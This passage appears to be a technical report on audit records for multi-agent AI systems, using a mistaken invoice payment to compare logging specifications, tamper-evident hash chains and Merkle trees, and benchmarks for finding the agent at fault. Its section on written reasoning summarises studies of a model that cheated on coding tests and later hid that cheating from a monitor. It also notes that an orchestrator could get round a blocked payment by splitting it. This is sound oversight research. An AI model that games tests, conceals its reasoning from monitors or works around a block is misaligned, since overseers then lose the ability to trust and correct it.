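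The draft is stronger on timing, requiring every record to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. A refusal must be recorded before the action would have run, since an entry written afterwards can't prove that anything was stopped. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two records for every payment and every delegation, one for the permission and one for the result. These would have given the invoice investigator a dated approval as well as a record of the payment.

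Agents that work in parallel are harder to log. Sharif's format allows only a single sequence of records per session, so the two converters would each need their own session. The record that starts a parallel session must refer to that session, but the draft's delegation fields include no named field for this reference, so two companies could both follow the draft and put it in different places.

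### Why a model name is not a version

In OpenTelemetry's example, a program requests `gpt-4` and receives a response from `gpt-4-0613`. The shorter name is an alias, which a provider can point at a newer model without any change to the customer's software. A log with only the alias would not show the switch. OpenTelemetry requires the requested name where it is available, but only recommends recording the name of the model that generated the response.

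Even the longer name does not identify everything that shaped the answer. The bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models would not have shown up in a model name. OpenTelemetry has a field for OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code for the configuration behind the model. If the code differs between two calls, an investigator knows that something changed at the provider, but not what. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random choice of words, helps with replay, but according to OpenTelemetry it only makes the same result more likely.

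The operator's prompts, settings and rules can also change while the model name stays the same. Sharif's specification requires a version number for the agent's software but makes the model's identifier optional. An operator who omits the identifier could replace the model, leave the agent's version unchanged, and still produce valid records. A rule that runs must use an approved model would then be undecidable, because the records would lack the field needed to check it.

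A *configuration hash* solves much of this. The operator puts everything it controls into one file: the model's exact name, the prompt, the settings, the tool descriptions, the version of each rule, and the data sources. A program writes the file in a fixed order so that the same configuration always produces the same text, then computes a hash of that text. The operator stores the file under its hash and puts the hash in every record. Two runs with the same hash had the same configuration. If the hashes differ, an investigator can compare the two files line by line.

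Sharif's draft recommends a configuration hash in the first record of each session and includes a record type for later changes. It does not define what the configuration must include. If a vendor leaves the prompt out, the hash will stay the same when the prompt changes, and the agent will appear unchanged in the records. Operators also have to keep the configuration files, because a new hash shows that something changed but not what.

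The record should identify the version of the data separately from the configuration, because a configuration may name a source without fixing its contents. If the configuration file sets a converter to use the latest rate table, the file's hash stays the same when the table changes. OpenTelemetry's identifier for a data source has the same weakness. Operators can solve this by keeping a *data snapshot*, which is a saved copy or numbered version that nobody can alter, and putting its number in the record. For a document search, the record should identify each passage the agent received and include a hash of its text. The same applies to an agent's stored memories, which the agent may rewrite between runs. Operators need to store each version only once, however many records refer to it.

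Sharif's draft has one field for a dataset's version, but only for sanctions lists. It has no equivalent for exchange rates, price lists or customer files, which can lead to the same kind of mistake.

### Constraint results

The existing specifications describe refusals in more detail than the checks behind them. In Sharif's format, a refused action can have one or more reasons from a list of nine, such as an agent lacking the required permission or a payment to a sanctioned party. Companies can add their own reasons, such as an exceeded limit. The format can also record which policy governed a decision, but it has no field for the limit or the value checked against it.

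OpenTelemetry has an event for evaluation results, which can hold a score and an explanation. Wang points out that the event only transports the result and that another program has to do the evaluating. A company could use the event for a spending check, but its definition doesn't specify which values to include. A GitHub user, slovingu8688-beep, argued in a proposal to the project that OpenTelemetry also lacks a standard event for an action that a system considered but deliberately did not carry out.

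A useful constraint result needs more than these fields provide:

- **The rule's identifier and version.** The limit may have been $45,000 last month, so "spending limit" alone doesn't show which test the payment passed.
- **The values tested, and where each came from.** For the invoice, these are the figure of $48,960, the record that produced it, and the limit of $50,000.
- **The verdict.** It should be a pass, a failure or an explicit statement that the check could not run. A check that crashed is otherwise easy to mistake for one that passed.
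- **The margin to the limit.** Here it is $1,040, or about 2% of the limit. Rules with a yes-or-no condition, such as whether an approval exists, have no margin.
- **Any override.** The record should show who or what let a blocked action through, why, and how long the exception lasts.

The margin shows how large an input error must be to change the verdict. The invoice would have reached the limit at a rate 2.1% higher than 1.02, and the true rate was 7.8% higher. An investigator who has the margin can see that correcting even a modest error in the rate would turn this pass into a failure, and so has good reason to check the rate first.

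Sharif's field for overrides records the person's role, their reason, and what the agent would have done. Sharif assumes that a human made the decision, but an orchestrator can also get around a block, by splitting a payment in two or sending it to a different checker, and investigators need the same information then. Kühlewind and Birkholz have a record for permission changes that includes the old and new permissions, what triggered the change, and who made it. If a manager had raised the limit for this one invoice, that record would explain why the checker refused the payment at first and allowed it a minute later.

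Logging only failures would have removed the main evidence in the invoice case, because the only check in the run was a pass. Without an entry for it, an investigator could not tell whether the checker had approved the payment or had never run. Operators may be tempted to omit passes because they are far more numerous than failures and look uninteresting.

Logging passed checks also helps the company find other payments affected by the same fault. Suppose it discovers the outdated table. Any amount converted at 1.02 should have been about 7.8% higher, so any check that passed on such an amount above roughly $46,364 should have failed. The company can search the log for passed checks with a margin below $3,636 whose amount came from the old table. If it had logged only failures, it would have to recalculate every payment from the original invoices.

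### The invoice's records

The records below describe the invoice run of 12 May, with shortened hashes and invented names. R0 is an earlier record of a change to one converter. The reader, checker and payer would also have model and configuration fields, omitted here for space.

```
R0  time: 2 April        type: configuration change
    changed_by: treasury-team     approved_by: finance-lead
    agent: converter-b            config: c81f -> 5d20

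R1  time: 09:00:01       actor: reader
    chain: clerk-7 > reader
    inputs: invoice-311 (hash 7a1c)
    output: 48,000 EUR            sent_to: converter-a, converter-b

R2  time: 09:00:03       actor: converter-a
    chain: clerk-7 > reader > converter-a
    model: model-x-2026-03        config: c81f
    inputs: R1                    data: rate-table v14
    tool: get_rate(EUR, USD) = 1.02
    output: 48,960 USD            sent_to: checker

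R3  time: 09:00:04       actor: converter-b
    chain: clerk-7 > reader > converter-b
    model: model-x-2026-03        config: 5d20
    inputs: R1                    data: rate-table v15
    tool: get_rate(EUR, USD) = 1.10
    output: 52,800 USD            sent_to: comparison-file

R4  time: 09:00:06       actor: checker
    chain: clerk-7 > reader > converter-a > checker
    inputs: R2                    rule: spending-limit v3
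    tested: 48,960 USD            limit: 50,000 USD
    verdict: pass                 margin: 1,040 USD
    override: none                sent_to: payer

R5  time: 09:00:08       actor: payer
    chain: clerk-7 > reader > converter-a > checker > payer
    inputs: R1, R4                authorised_by: R4
    tool: pay(invoice-311, 48,000 EUR) = 52,800 USD debited
    outcome: success              attempts: 1
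```

The investigation starts from a $52,800 debit that an accountant noticed on the bank statement. Each query uses the answer to an earlier one.

| Query | Answer | Field it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which tool call caused the debit? | R5, the payment of invoice 311 | Tool arguments and results |
| 2. What authorised R5? | R4, a pass under version 3 of the spending limit | Link to the authorising record, and the rule's version |
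| 3. What did the check compare? | $48,960 with $50,000 | Values tested |
| 4. Where did $48,960 come from? | R2, which multiplied 48,000 euros by 1.02 | Input references |
| 5. Was the rate valid on 12 May? | No. Version 14 of the table expired on 31 March | Data version, and a stored copy of the table |
| 6. Did any other agent convert the invoice? | R3 did, and got $52,800 four seconds before the payment | Input references and times |
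| 7. Who received that second figure? | Only a file for comparisons | Receiver |
| 8. Why did the converters use different tables? | Their configurations differ in one line, which names the table | Configuration hash, and the stored files |
| 9. Why did only one configuration change? | On 2 April the treasury team updated converter-b alone, and the finance lead approved it | Change record, with the approver |

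After the third query, the investigator can rule out a checker that misapplied its rule. The investigator finds the error with the fifth query and traces it to the converter's configuration with the eighth. Both converters ran the same model, so if the log had recorded only model names, the investigator would have had reason to suspect that one of them had made a random mistake. The investigator might then have replayed converter-a many times and got 1.02 every time, without learning why.

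The seventh query also helps establish responsibility. No record links the second converter's figure to the checker or the payer, so neither agent ignored a warning it had received.

The investigator can't complete this sequence of queries if a field it depends on is missing. Without the amount that the check tested, the investigator can't answer the third query or tell whether the checker received a wrong figure or misread a correct one. The fifth query can't be answered without the table's version. Sharif's required fields alone would provide neither, because tool arguments are hashed and versions are recorded only for sanctions lists. OpenTelemetry's default settings would show the order of the calls and the models involved, but not what the agents wrote to each other. The example records from Kühlewind and Birkholz would identify the clerk behind the payment, but they contain no amounts.

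A company that wants to answer all nine queries today therefore has to combine the specifications and add fields of its own. Sharif's draft allows extra fields in the section of each record that holds details of the action, and programs that process the record should preserve fields there that they don't recognise. The draft forbids raw input, however, and it is less clear whether a tested amount counts as such. The worked example shows the 500 pounds openly, so a strict reading would rule out Sharif's own record.

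### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the action. The specifications take a cautious approach to recording it. Sharif provides an optional field for a hash of the reasoning and forbids logging the text. Greptime lists a field for reasoning tokens among OpenTelemetry's additions, but the field records only the number of tokens. Kühlewind and Birkholz list reasoning among the sensitive contents of an audit record, but include it only where the model's provider exposes it.

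There is good evidence that an agent's written reasoning can reveal its intent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. In its reasoning, the model often wrote down what it planned to do. A second model that could read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. This supports the argument in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) that investigators need traces of an agent's decisions.

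A model's stated reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models test questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an auditor can't use length or detail as a sign of reliability. This fits the low rank that the 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* gives to agents' reports about themselves.

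These results are compatible, because the tasks differed. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing about it, but a long plan to cheat on a programming task is harder to carry out without notes. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. When a task was hard enough that the model needed to write out its steps, it had trouble hiding them from a monitor without substantial help. Training can make this kind of monitoring less effective, though. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it stopped writing about it but kept cheating.

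An investigator should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it omits. If converter-a had written that the table looked out of date but that it would use the table anyway to finish the task, the investigator would have a strong lead to check against the table's version in R2. If the checker's reasoning mentioned only the amount and the limit, that would be weak evidence that the supplier's request for prompt payment had no effect on the approval, and the investigator would still need a replay to find out.

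## Keeping the record complete and unaltered, and what it costs

An investigator can rely on the invoice's records only if nobody has changed them since 12 May and none is missing. Cryptography makes changes easy to detect and adds little overhead. It helps much less with missing records, which usually go unnoticed unless someone else also kept a record.

### Hash chains and signatures

In a hash chain, each record stores the hash of the record before it. In Sharif's draft, the recorder writes the whole previous record in a fixed form, so that spacing and field order can't affect the hash, then computes the hash and puts it in the new record. The first record's hash field is empty because no record comes before it.

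The table shows three of the invoice's records linked this way, with shortened, invented hashes. Suppose someone later edits R2 to name version 15 of the rate table instead of version 14.

| Record | Content | Stored hash of the previous record | Own hash before the edit | Own hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Conversion at 1.02, rate-table v14 | none | 3f9a | c95d |
| R4 | Check of $48,960 against $50,000: pass | 3f9a | b204 | b204 |
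| R5 | Payment of the invoice | b204 | 77e1 | 77e1 |

R4 still stores 3f9a, but R2 now hashes to c95d, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The editor could hide it by storing c95d in R4, but that would change R4's own hash. R5 would then need a new value too, and R5's hash would no longer be 77e1. A computer can redo a whole chain very quickly, so the chain protects R2 only if someone has kept a copy of 77e1 where the editor can't alter it.

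The last record is the weakest point, because no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain exposed the tampering at every position except the last. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, has a similar gap. Its log reveals edits, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing records how long the log should be. Sharif's draft ends each session with a record that holds the number of records and a hash computed over the chain, which closes the gap if someone keeps a copy elsewhere.

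A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a secret key, who uses the key to compute a value from the record's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but producing it requires the secret key. An intruder without the key could no longer repair the chain after editing R2. A company that signs its own log still could, and an outsider would see a valid chain. Signing late also leaves a gap because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a signature added today can't show that nobody changed the record yesterday.

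### Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow every link from that record to a hash they already trust. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, while their own method needed 3 KB.

The method builds on the Merkle tree. In a log of eight records, the recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash, called the root, depends on every record. To prove that the third record is in the log, the owner supplies the record and three hashes: one for the fourth record, one for the first pair, and one for the last four records. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million records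 needs about 27 hashes.

Small proofs help when companies don't want to show each other their full logs. The company could prove to its supplier that the payment record is in the log without disclosing any other payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event's content with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

Crosby and Wallach use the same kind of tree to prove that today's log extends yesterday's. The owner supplies enough hashes for the auditor to rebuild both roots. If the owner had changed earlier entries, the hashes would not reproduce both roots. Someone has to request these proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest, and they note that tampering cannot be detected if nobody examines the log.

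### Lodging a digest with an outside party

A dishonest owner could keep two versions of a log, each valid on its own, and show one to an auditor and the other to a business partner. Neither reader could detect this from their own version. The usual remedy is to deposit a digest, such as the latest root, with an outside party at regular intervals. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such split histories, comparison with the deposited digests revealed all ten, while hash chains and Merkle trees revealed none.

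The outside party could be a timestamping authority, a public log that accepts only additions, or a public blockchain. Companies that use one of the first two have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain because it doesn't require this agreement, which suits companies that never planned for a dispute. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and they accept that a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper where the parties have already chosen an auditor. They did not test those alternatives.

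The cost depends on how often the owner records a digest on the blockchain. Suppose an agent produces one event per second and the owner records a digest every 100 events. An intruder could then rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of events without contradicting a digest. Recording the digests for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements from 100 test transactions with assumed fees. Recording a digest every 1,000 events would cost a tenth as much, but an intruder could rewrite about the last 17 minutes.

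A digest is no substitute for a backup. If the company loses the records, the digest proves only that a log existed.

### The four integrity levels

Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection from 0 to 3. The last column of the table adds the main weakness that remains at each level.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry unnoticed |
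| 1: append-only | The store does not allow deletion or reordering | Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the store |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Someone who can rewrite the whole log can repair the links |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | The holder of the key can sign a second history |

The scale has no level for lodging a digest outside the company, so a company could reach the top level with a log it can still rewrite and sign again. A buyer who hears that a vendor's logs are signed should also ask who holds the key and who outside the vendor has a recent digest.

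### What a valid log cannot show

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when it was written. R2 records the wrong amount, $48,960, and a signature would preserve that error. The methods also can't show whether an entry was deliberately false from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee nothing about entries written after an intruder has taken full control of the recording machine, and Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could put garbage into their log.

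The methods also cannot show that the log is complete. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with proper approval, and logs them. In the second, it also sends an unapproved email and does not log it. The agent's log is the same in both cases, and every hash and signature is valid, so an auditor who has only this log can never confirm that all the emails had approval. One email known to have come from the agent is enough to refute the claim, if a complete record of approvals contains none for it.

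Zhao applies this to a hypothetical company whose agent sends documents to outsiders. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the fourth email.

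Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's surrounding program keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

Approvals raise the same problem, because the agent's own interface often records them. In another of Zhao's examples, a chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has none on file. The firm's policy required a permission, so the email broke the policy despite the logged confirmation. If a manager had overridden the limit to let the invoice through, an auditor would want a record of the override from a source other than the payer agent.

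### Recorders outside the agent's reach

Sharif's draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, and recommends an independent recorder for the rest. The recorder could be a gateway that handles the agent's traffic and signs the records with its own key. *HANSARD* (2026), a reference design for investigating systems of agents, places recorders at five points: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegations. Each recorder numbers the entries for each channel separately, so a gap in the numbering shows that an entry is missing.

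A payment through a channel without a recorder, such as a forgotten test account at the bank, would still leave no gap in the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That would make it harder for a company to switch off the recorder unnoticed, but the researchers have not built it.

Operators can also compare the sender's record of a handoff with the receiver's. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that creates one span when an agent sends a message and a linked span when the next agent receives it. If both spans include a hash of the message, the comparison has four main outcomes.

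| Sender's record | Receiver's record | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present, same hash | The message arrived unchanged, though its content may still be wrong |
| Present | Present, different hash | Something changed the message on the way, or the two sides hashed different forms of it |
| Present | Missing | The message never arrived, or the receiver did not log it |
| Missing | Present | The sender did not log the message, or someone else used its identity |

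For the invoice, matching records from converter-a and the checker would rule out a change to $48,960 in transit. A match is much stronger evidence when the two agents belong to different companies, because one administrator could alter both records if they are in the same database. The comparison fails if neither side logged the message.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an agent's action issue a signed receipt and send it to a log. The agent's owner can then prove that each receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator has returned all of them. If the operator returned only ten of twenty receipts, those ten would still pass every cryptographic check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having receivers send each receipt to several independent logs.

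### The time these methods take

Published timings range from under a microsecond to several milliseconds, mainly because they cover different work. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls inside the operating system, and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) describes one that signs and verifies agents' operations.

| Source | What the timing covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Adding one entry to a hash chain | 0.73 microseconds |
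| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event with all their protections | 48 microseconds (median) |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Producing one signature | about 102 microseconds |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | 174 microseconds (average) |
| *Governed MCP* | Saving one entry so that it survives a restart | about 1 millisecond |
| Sharif | Preparing, hashing and signing one record | about 2 milliseconds |
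| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting a tool call and checking it against rules | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |

In *Governed MCP*, saving an entry reliably takes over a thousand times as long as adding it to the chain, so hashing is clearly not the slow part. *Governed MCP* leaves out reliable saving because of its effect on speed, so its chain does not continue across restarts. Bindschaedler and colleagues' figure compares with 20 microseconds for plain logging and comes from 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events. Occasional events took about 30 milliseconds, when the system also prepared a digest for the blockchain.

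Aegis has the slowest figure in the table. It is a program that sits between an agent and its tools, decides whether to allow each call, block it or refer it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, 95% took no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% no more than 23.1. A typical model call takes 1 to 30 seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay.

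False alarms could be a bigger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, a task with 100 harmless calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Some of the paper's authors also built Aegis, and they acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen the evidence.

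Tracing everything also adds little delay. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that full OpenTelemetry tracing lengthened agent requests by 0.1%.

### Storage and sampling

Full traces take up a lot of space. In the XPerf measurements they averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest reached 27.46 MB. Sharif's records, which hold hashes instead of text, typically take 500 to 2,000 bytes each. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans in a typical run, with 64 in one representative case. At one record per span, 64 records of 2,000 bytes would take 128 KB, about 3% of the average full trace.

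A company that handled 10,000 requests a day would accumulate roughly 470 GB a year at the smaller size and 17 TB at the larger. This is a rough guide because the figures come from different systems. Most of the difference comes from readable text, which investigators need to learn what the agents told each other.

Duplicate data takes up some of the storage. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tested several agent frameworks on the same scripted task, which involved three file reads and 183 KB of data. One framework stored 1.03 times that amount and another 6.86 times. A third, LangGraph, stored 3.24 times that amount when the agent requested all the files together and 7.40 times when it requested them one by one, because it saved its state after every step. The extra copies help a program resume after a crash, but an investigator may learn little more from them than from the first copy.

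Sampling also saves space. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an agent that weighs the savings against the lost detail, recommends a sampling policy and removes traces accordingly. An operator using such an agent would need to deny it access to the audit trail. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small record of every run, keep the full text of every run that moved money or changed data, and sample the text of the rest. The full text of even a routine payment, such as the invoice, would then be available when the accountant asked for it.

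Deletion also has to leave the integrity checks working. If an operator simply removes a record from a hash chain, the result looks like tampering. Sharif's draft replaces the record with a marker that holds the original's hash and the reason for deletion, so auditors can still follow the chain. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets the owner prove that they removed only events that an agreed rule allowed.

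### When the logs are gone

Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for example after someone copies it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to work out which agent wrote which part.

A language model picks each token according to a list of probabilities. The method gives every agent a secret key and uses it to slightly raise the probability of some tokens and lower that of others. An auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of 64 tokens against them to find the best match. Where the best match changes, one agent's text probably ends and another's begins.

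With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right author. The auditor had only the text and the keys, without logs or agent names. Two older methods of marking text, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74 to 84%. Language models guessing the authors from unmarked text got fewer than a third of the tokens right.

A second experiment tested a harder task, identifying which agent had caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs, used the hidden signals to restore them, and had a small language model name the agent at fault. It was right in about 21 to 24% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript. The same model was right in 33 to 54% of cases on marked transcripts with the names intact. That is the proper comparison, because the earlier 82 to 87% was for identifying which agent wrote something,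 which is a different task.

Without the signals, accuracy was 0 to 4%. This baseline is very weak because the transcripts no longer contained the names the model had to give. Restoring the names helped, but even with the original names, the small model often blamed the wrong agent.

The method also requires every agent to mark its text from the start and the auditor to have the keys. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by no more than 2.4 percentage points, while translating it into Chinese and back reduced it by more than 5. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signals.

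For the invoice, the signals might show which agent wrote a paragraph in a payment report. They could not recover the exchange rate, the version of the table or the result of the check, and a message containing only "48,960 USD" would be too short to carry a usable signal.

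## Experiments on finding the responsible agent and step from logs

An investigator with a complete and unaltered log still has to find the cause of the failure in it. A person could read the invoice's five records in a minute, but the failed runs in one recent collection average 156 steps. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search. They give a program the log of a failed run, have it identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, and compare its answer with a label, usually chosen by human experts. On the oldest of these tests, the best program identifies the right agent in about 77% of runs and the exact step in about 45%. On the longest logs, the best figures are 51% and 24%.

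### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most of the tests define the decisive step by the effect of a hypothetical correction. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting what agent *i* did at step *t* would have turned the failure into a success, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise. The decisive step is the earliest step in the run with Δ = 1, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

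Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently, as the first step after which every possible continuation of the run fails. An early mistake doesn't count as long as a later agent still has the job of catching it.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. Correcting the first agent would have let the task succeed, so that agent is responsible under the first definition. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because the run was recoverable until the verifier missed the error. A program that names the agent responsible under one definition gets no credit on a test that uses the other.

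In the invoice case, converter-a is responsible under the first definition. Under the second, the answer depends on the checker's instructions. If its instructions were to confirm the date of the exchange rate, its approval was the decisive step. If they were only to compare a figure with a limit, no step after the conversion would have stopped the payment, and the converter is again responsible. An investigator can't determine which agent was responsible under the second definition from a log that omits the checker's instructions.

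*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for handoffs. If an instruction already contains the error and the receiving agent carries it out, the instruction is the decisive step. A step by the receiver counts as decisive only if it departs from the instruction or introduces a new error. The rule is much less clear when the instruction is vague rather than wrong. For example, Anthropic's orchestrator told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, and one of them looked into 2021. The instruction wasn't wrong and the subagent didn't disobey it, so it is unclear which step the rule would treat as decisive.

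A third approach is to mark several points instead of one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, recording the decisive error, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a particular folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. By step 6 it was committed to working in the wrong place, and the first error message came at step 23. Across all runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery at about step 12, and the median visible sign at about step 16. An investigator who checks only the step before the error message will therefore usually miss the decisive error.

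Looking for the first mistake doesn't work either, because agents made and recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs in the same study.

### How far accuracy has risen

Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025, started this line of research. A benchmark is a set of test cases with known answers, and this one has 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, 126 of the runs came from teams of agents that a program had assembled, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with an orchestrator. Human experts labelled the runs over several rounds until they agreed.

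The experiments tested three ways of giving a log to a language model. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped when it judged that it had found the error. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the error, then repeated this with the chosen half until a single step remained.

The table compares these methods with three later ones in tests where the program was also given the correct answer to the original question. *AgenTracer* trained a model for the task, and FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical patterns. CHIEF is the graph method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, who compiled the table's figures.

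| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step | 36.0% | 6.6% | 39.7% | 27.4% |
| Halving | 51.7% | 6.9% | 44.1% | 24.0% |
| AgenTracer | 69.1% | 20.7% | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
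| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% |

Reading the whole log at once worked moderately well for finding the responsible agent but poorly for finding the step. On the automatic teams, whose logs are short, it found the step less often than random guessing.

Better methods explain only part of the later improvement. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reran the three original methods and two newer ones on Who&When with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all five found the exact step in 30 to 36% of runs. In the earlier comparison, reading the whole log at once had found it in about 11% of runs. The two teams' set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a method that beat simple prompting in 2025 may not beat it with a current model. *RecordRoute* (November 2026) reports further gains over two other recent methods on three benchmarks.

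The same five methods did much worse on LongRCA Bench, where they found the exact step in 3 to 13% of runs. The benchmark has 1,140 failed runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, and none of the failures was staged. The median run continues for 48 steps after the decisive step, while entire runs in Who&When average 22 steps. In one example, a travel agent read a nightly price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a different sum in the budget but not the lodging cost.

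Zhang, Feng and colleagues did better by using the handoffs. Their method, RCTA, summarises the log in segments, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then looks up the instruction that came before each step, so that the model can judge whether the error was already in the instruction. RCTA found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, came within five steps in 37.4%, and identified the right role in 51.1%. Always choosing the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right in 40.3% of runs. All five older methods scored lower than that, at 19 to 28%.

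### What full traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the 184 runs can't be reliably diagnosed from such logs. To measure the effect of the missing inputs, they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by three systems. A program between the agents and their language model recorded every request and response, so each trace includes the full input to each step. The traces also contain a description of the system: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them.

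The researchers then removed parts of the traces and measured how well a model that could browse them found the cause.

| What the trace contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is the most direct evidence available on what a record should contain. Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. Adding only the inputs to the outputs raised agent accuracy by 3 points and adding only the system description raised it by 2, but adding both raised it by 12. This is probably because identifying the responsible agent requires knowing both what it was supposed to do and what information it received. Whether the checker was correct or careless in approving $48,960 depends on its instructions,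 and an investigator can assess those instructions only by seeing which figures it received.

The absolute numbers are dated because the main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The smaller differences amount to only a few runs out of 220. Even a stronger model would have to guess missing context, though its guesses would probably be better.

Zhao, Li and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They showed it the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. When the model had only the task's name, it caught 18% of these unrecoverable runs. When it also had the task's main requirements, it caught 29%. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%.

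These results suggest that some current logging defaults could make it harder to find the responsible agent and step. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, or with Sharif's hashes alone, an investigator would have less information than the outputs-only traces in the table provide. Keeping the system description, however, takes very few resources.

Even with full traces, most decisive steps went unidentified, and errors early in a run were the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan may show no effect until a later action fails.

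### Tracing an error backwards through a graph

CHIEF tries to address this by working out which steps depended on which before searching for the responsible agent and step. It has three stages, each of which relies mainly on a language model.

In the first stage, the model divides the log into subtasks, guided by two worked solutions to similar questions, and then checks its division against the log. For each agent in a subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought and did, and the result. It then links subtasks, agents, and steps where one used data from another. For the invoice, the subtasks would be reading, converting, checking and paying, with a data link from the conversion to the check.

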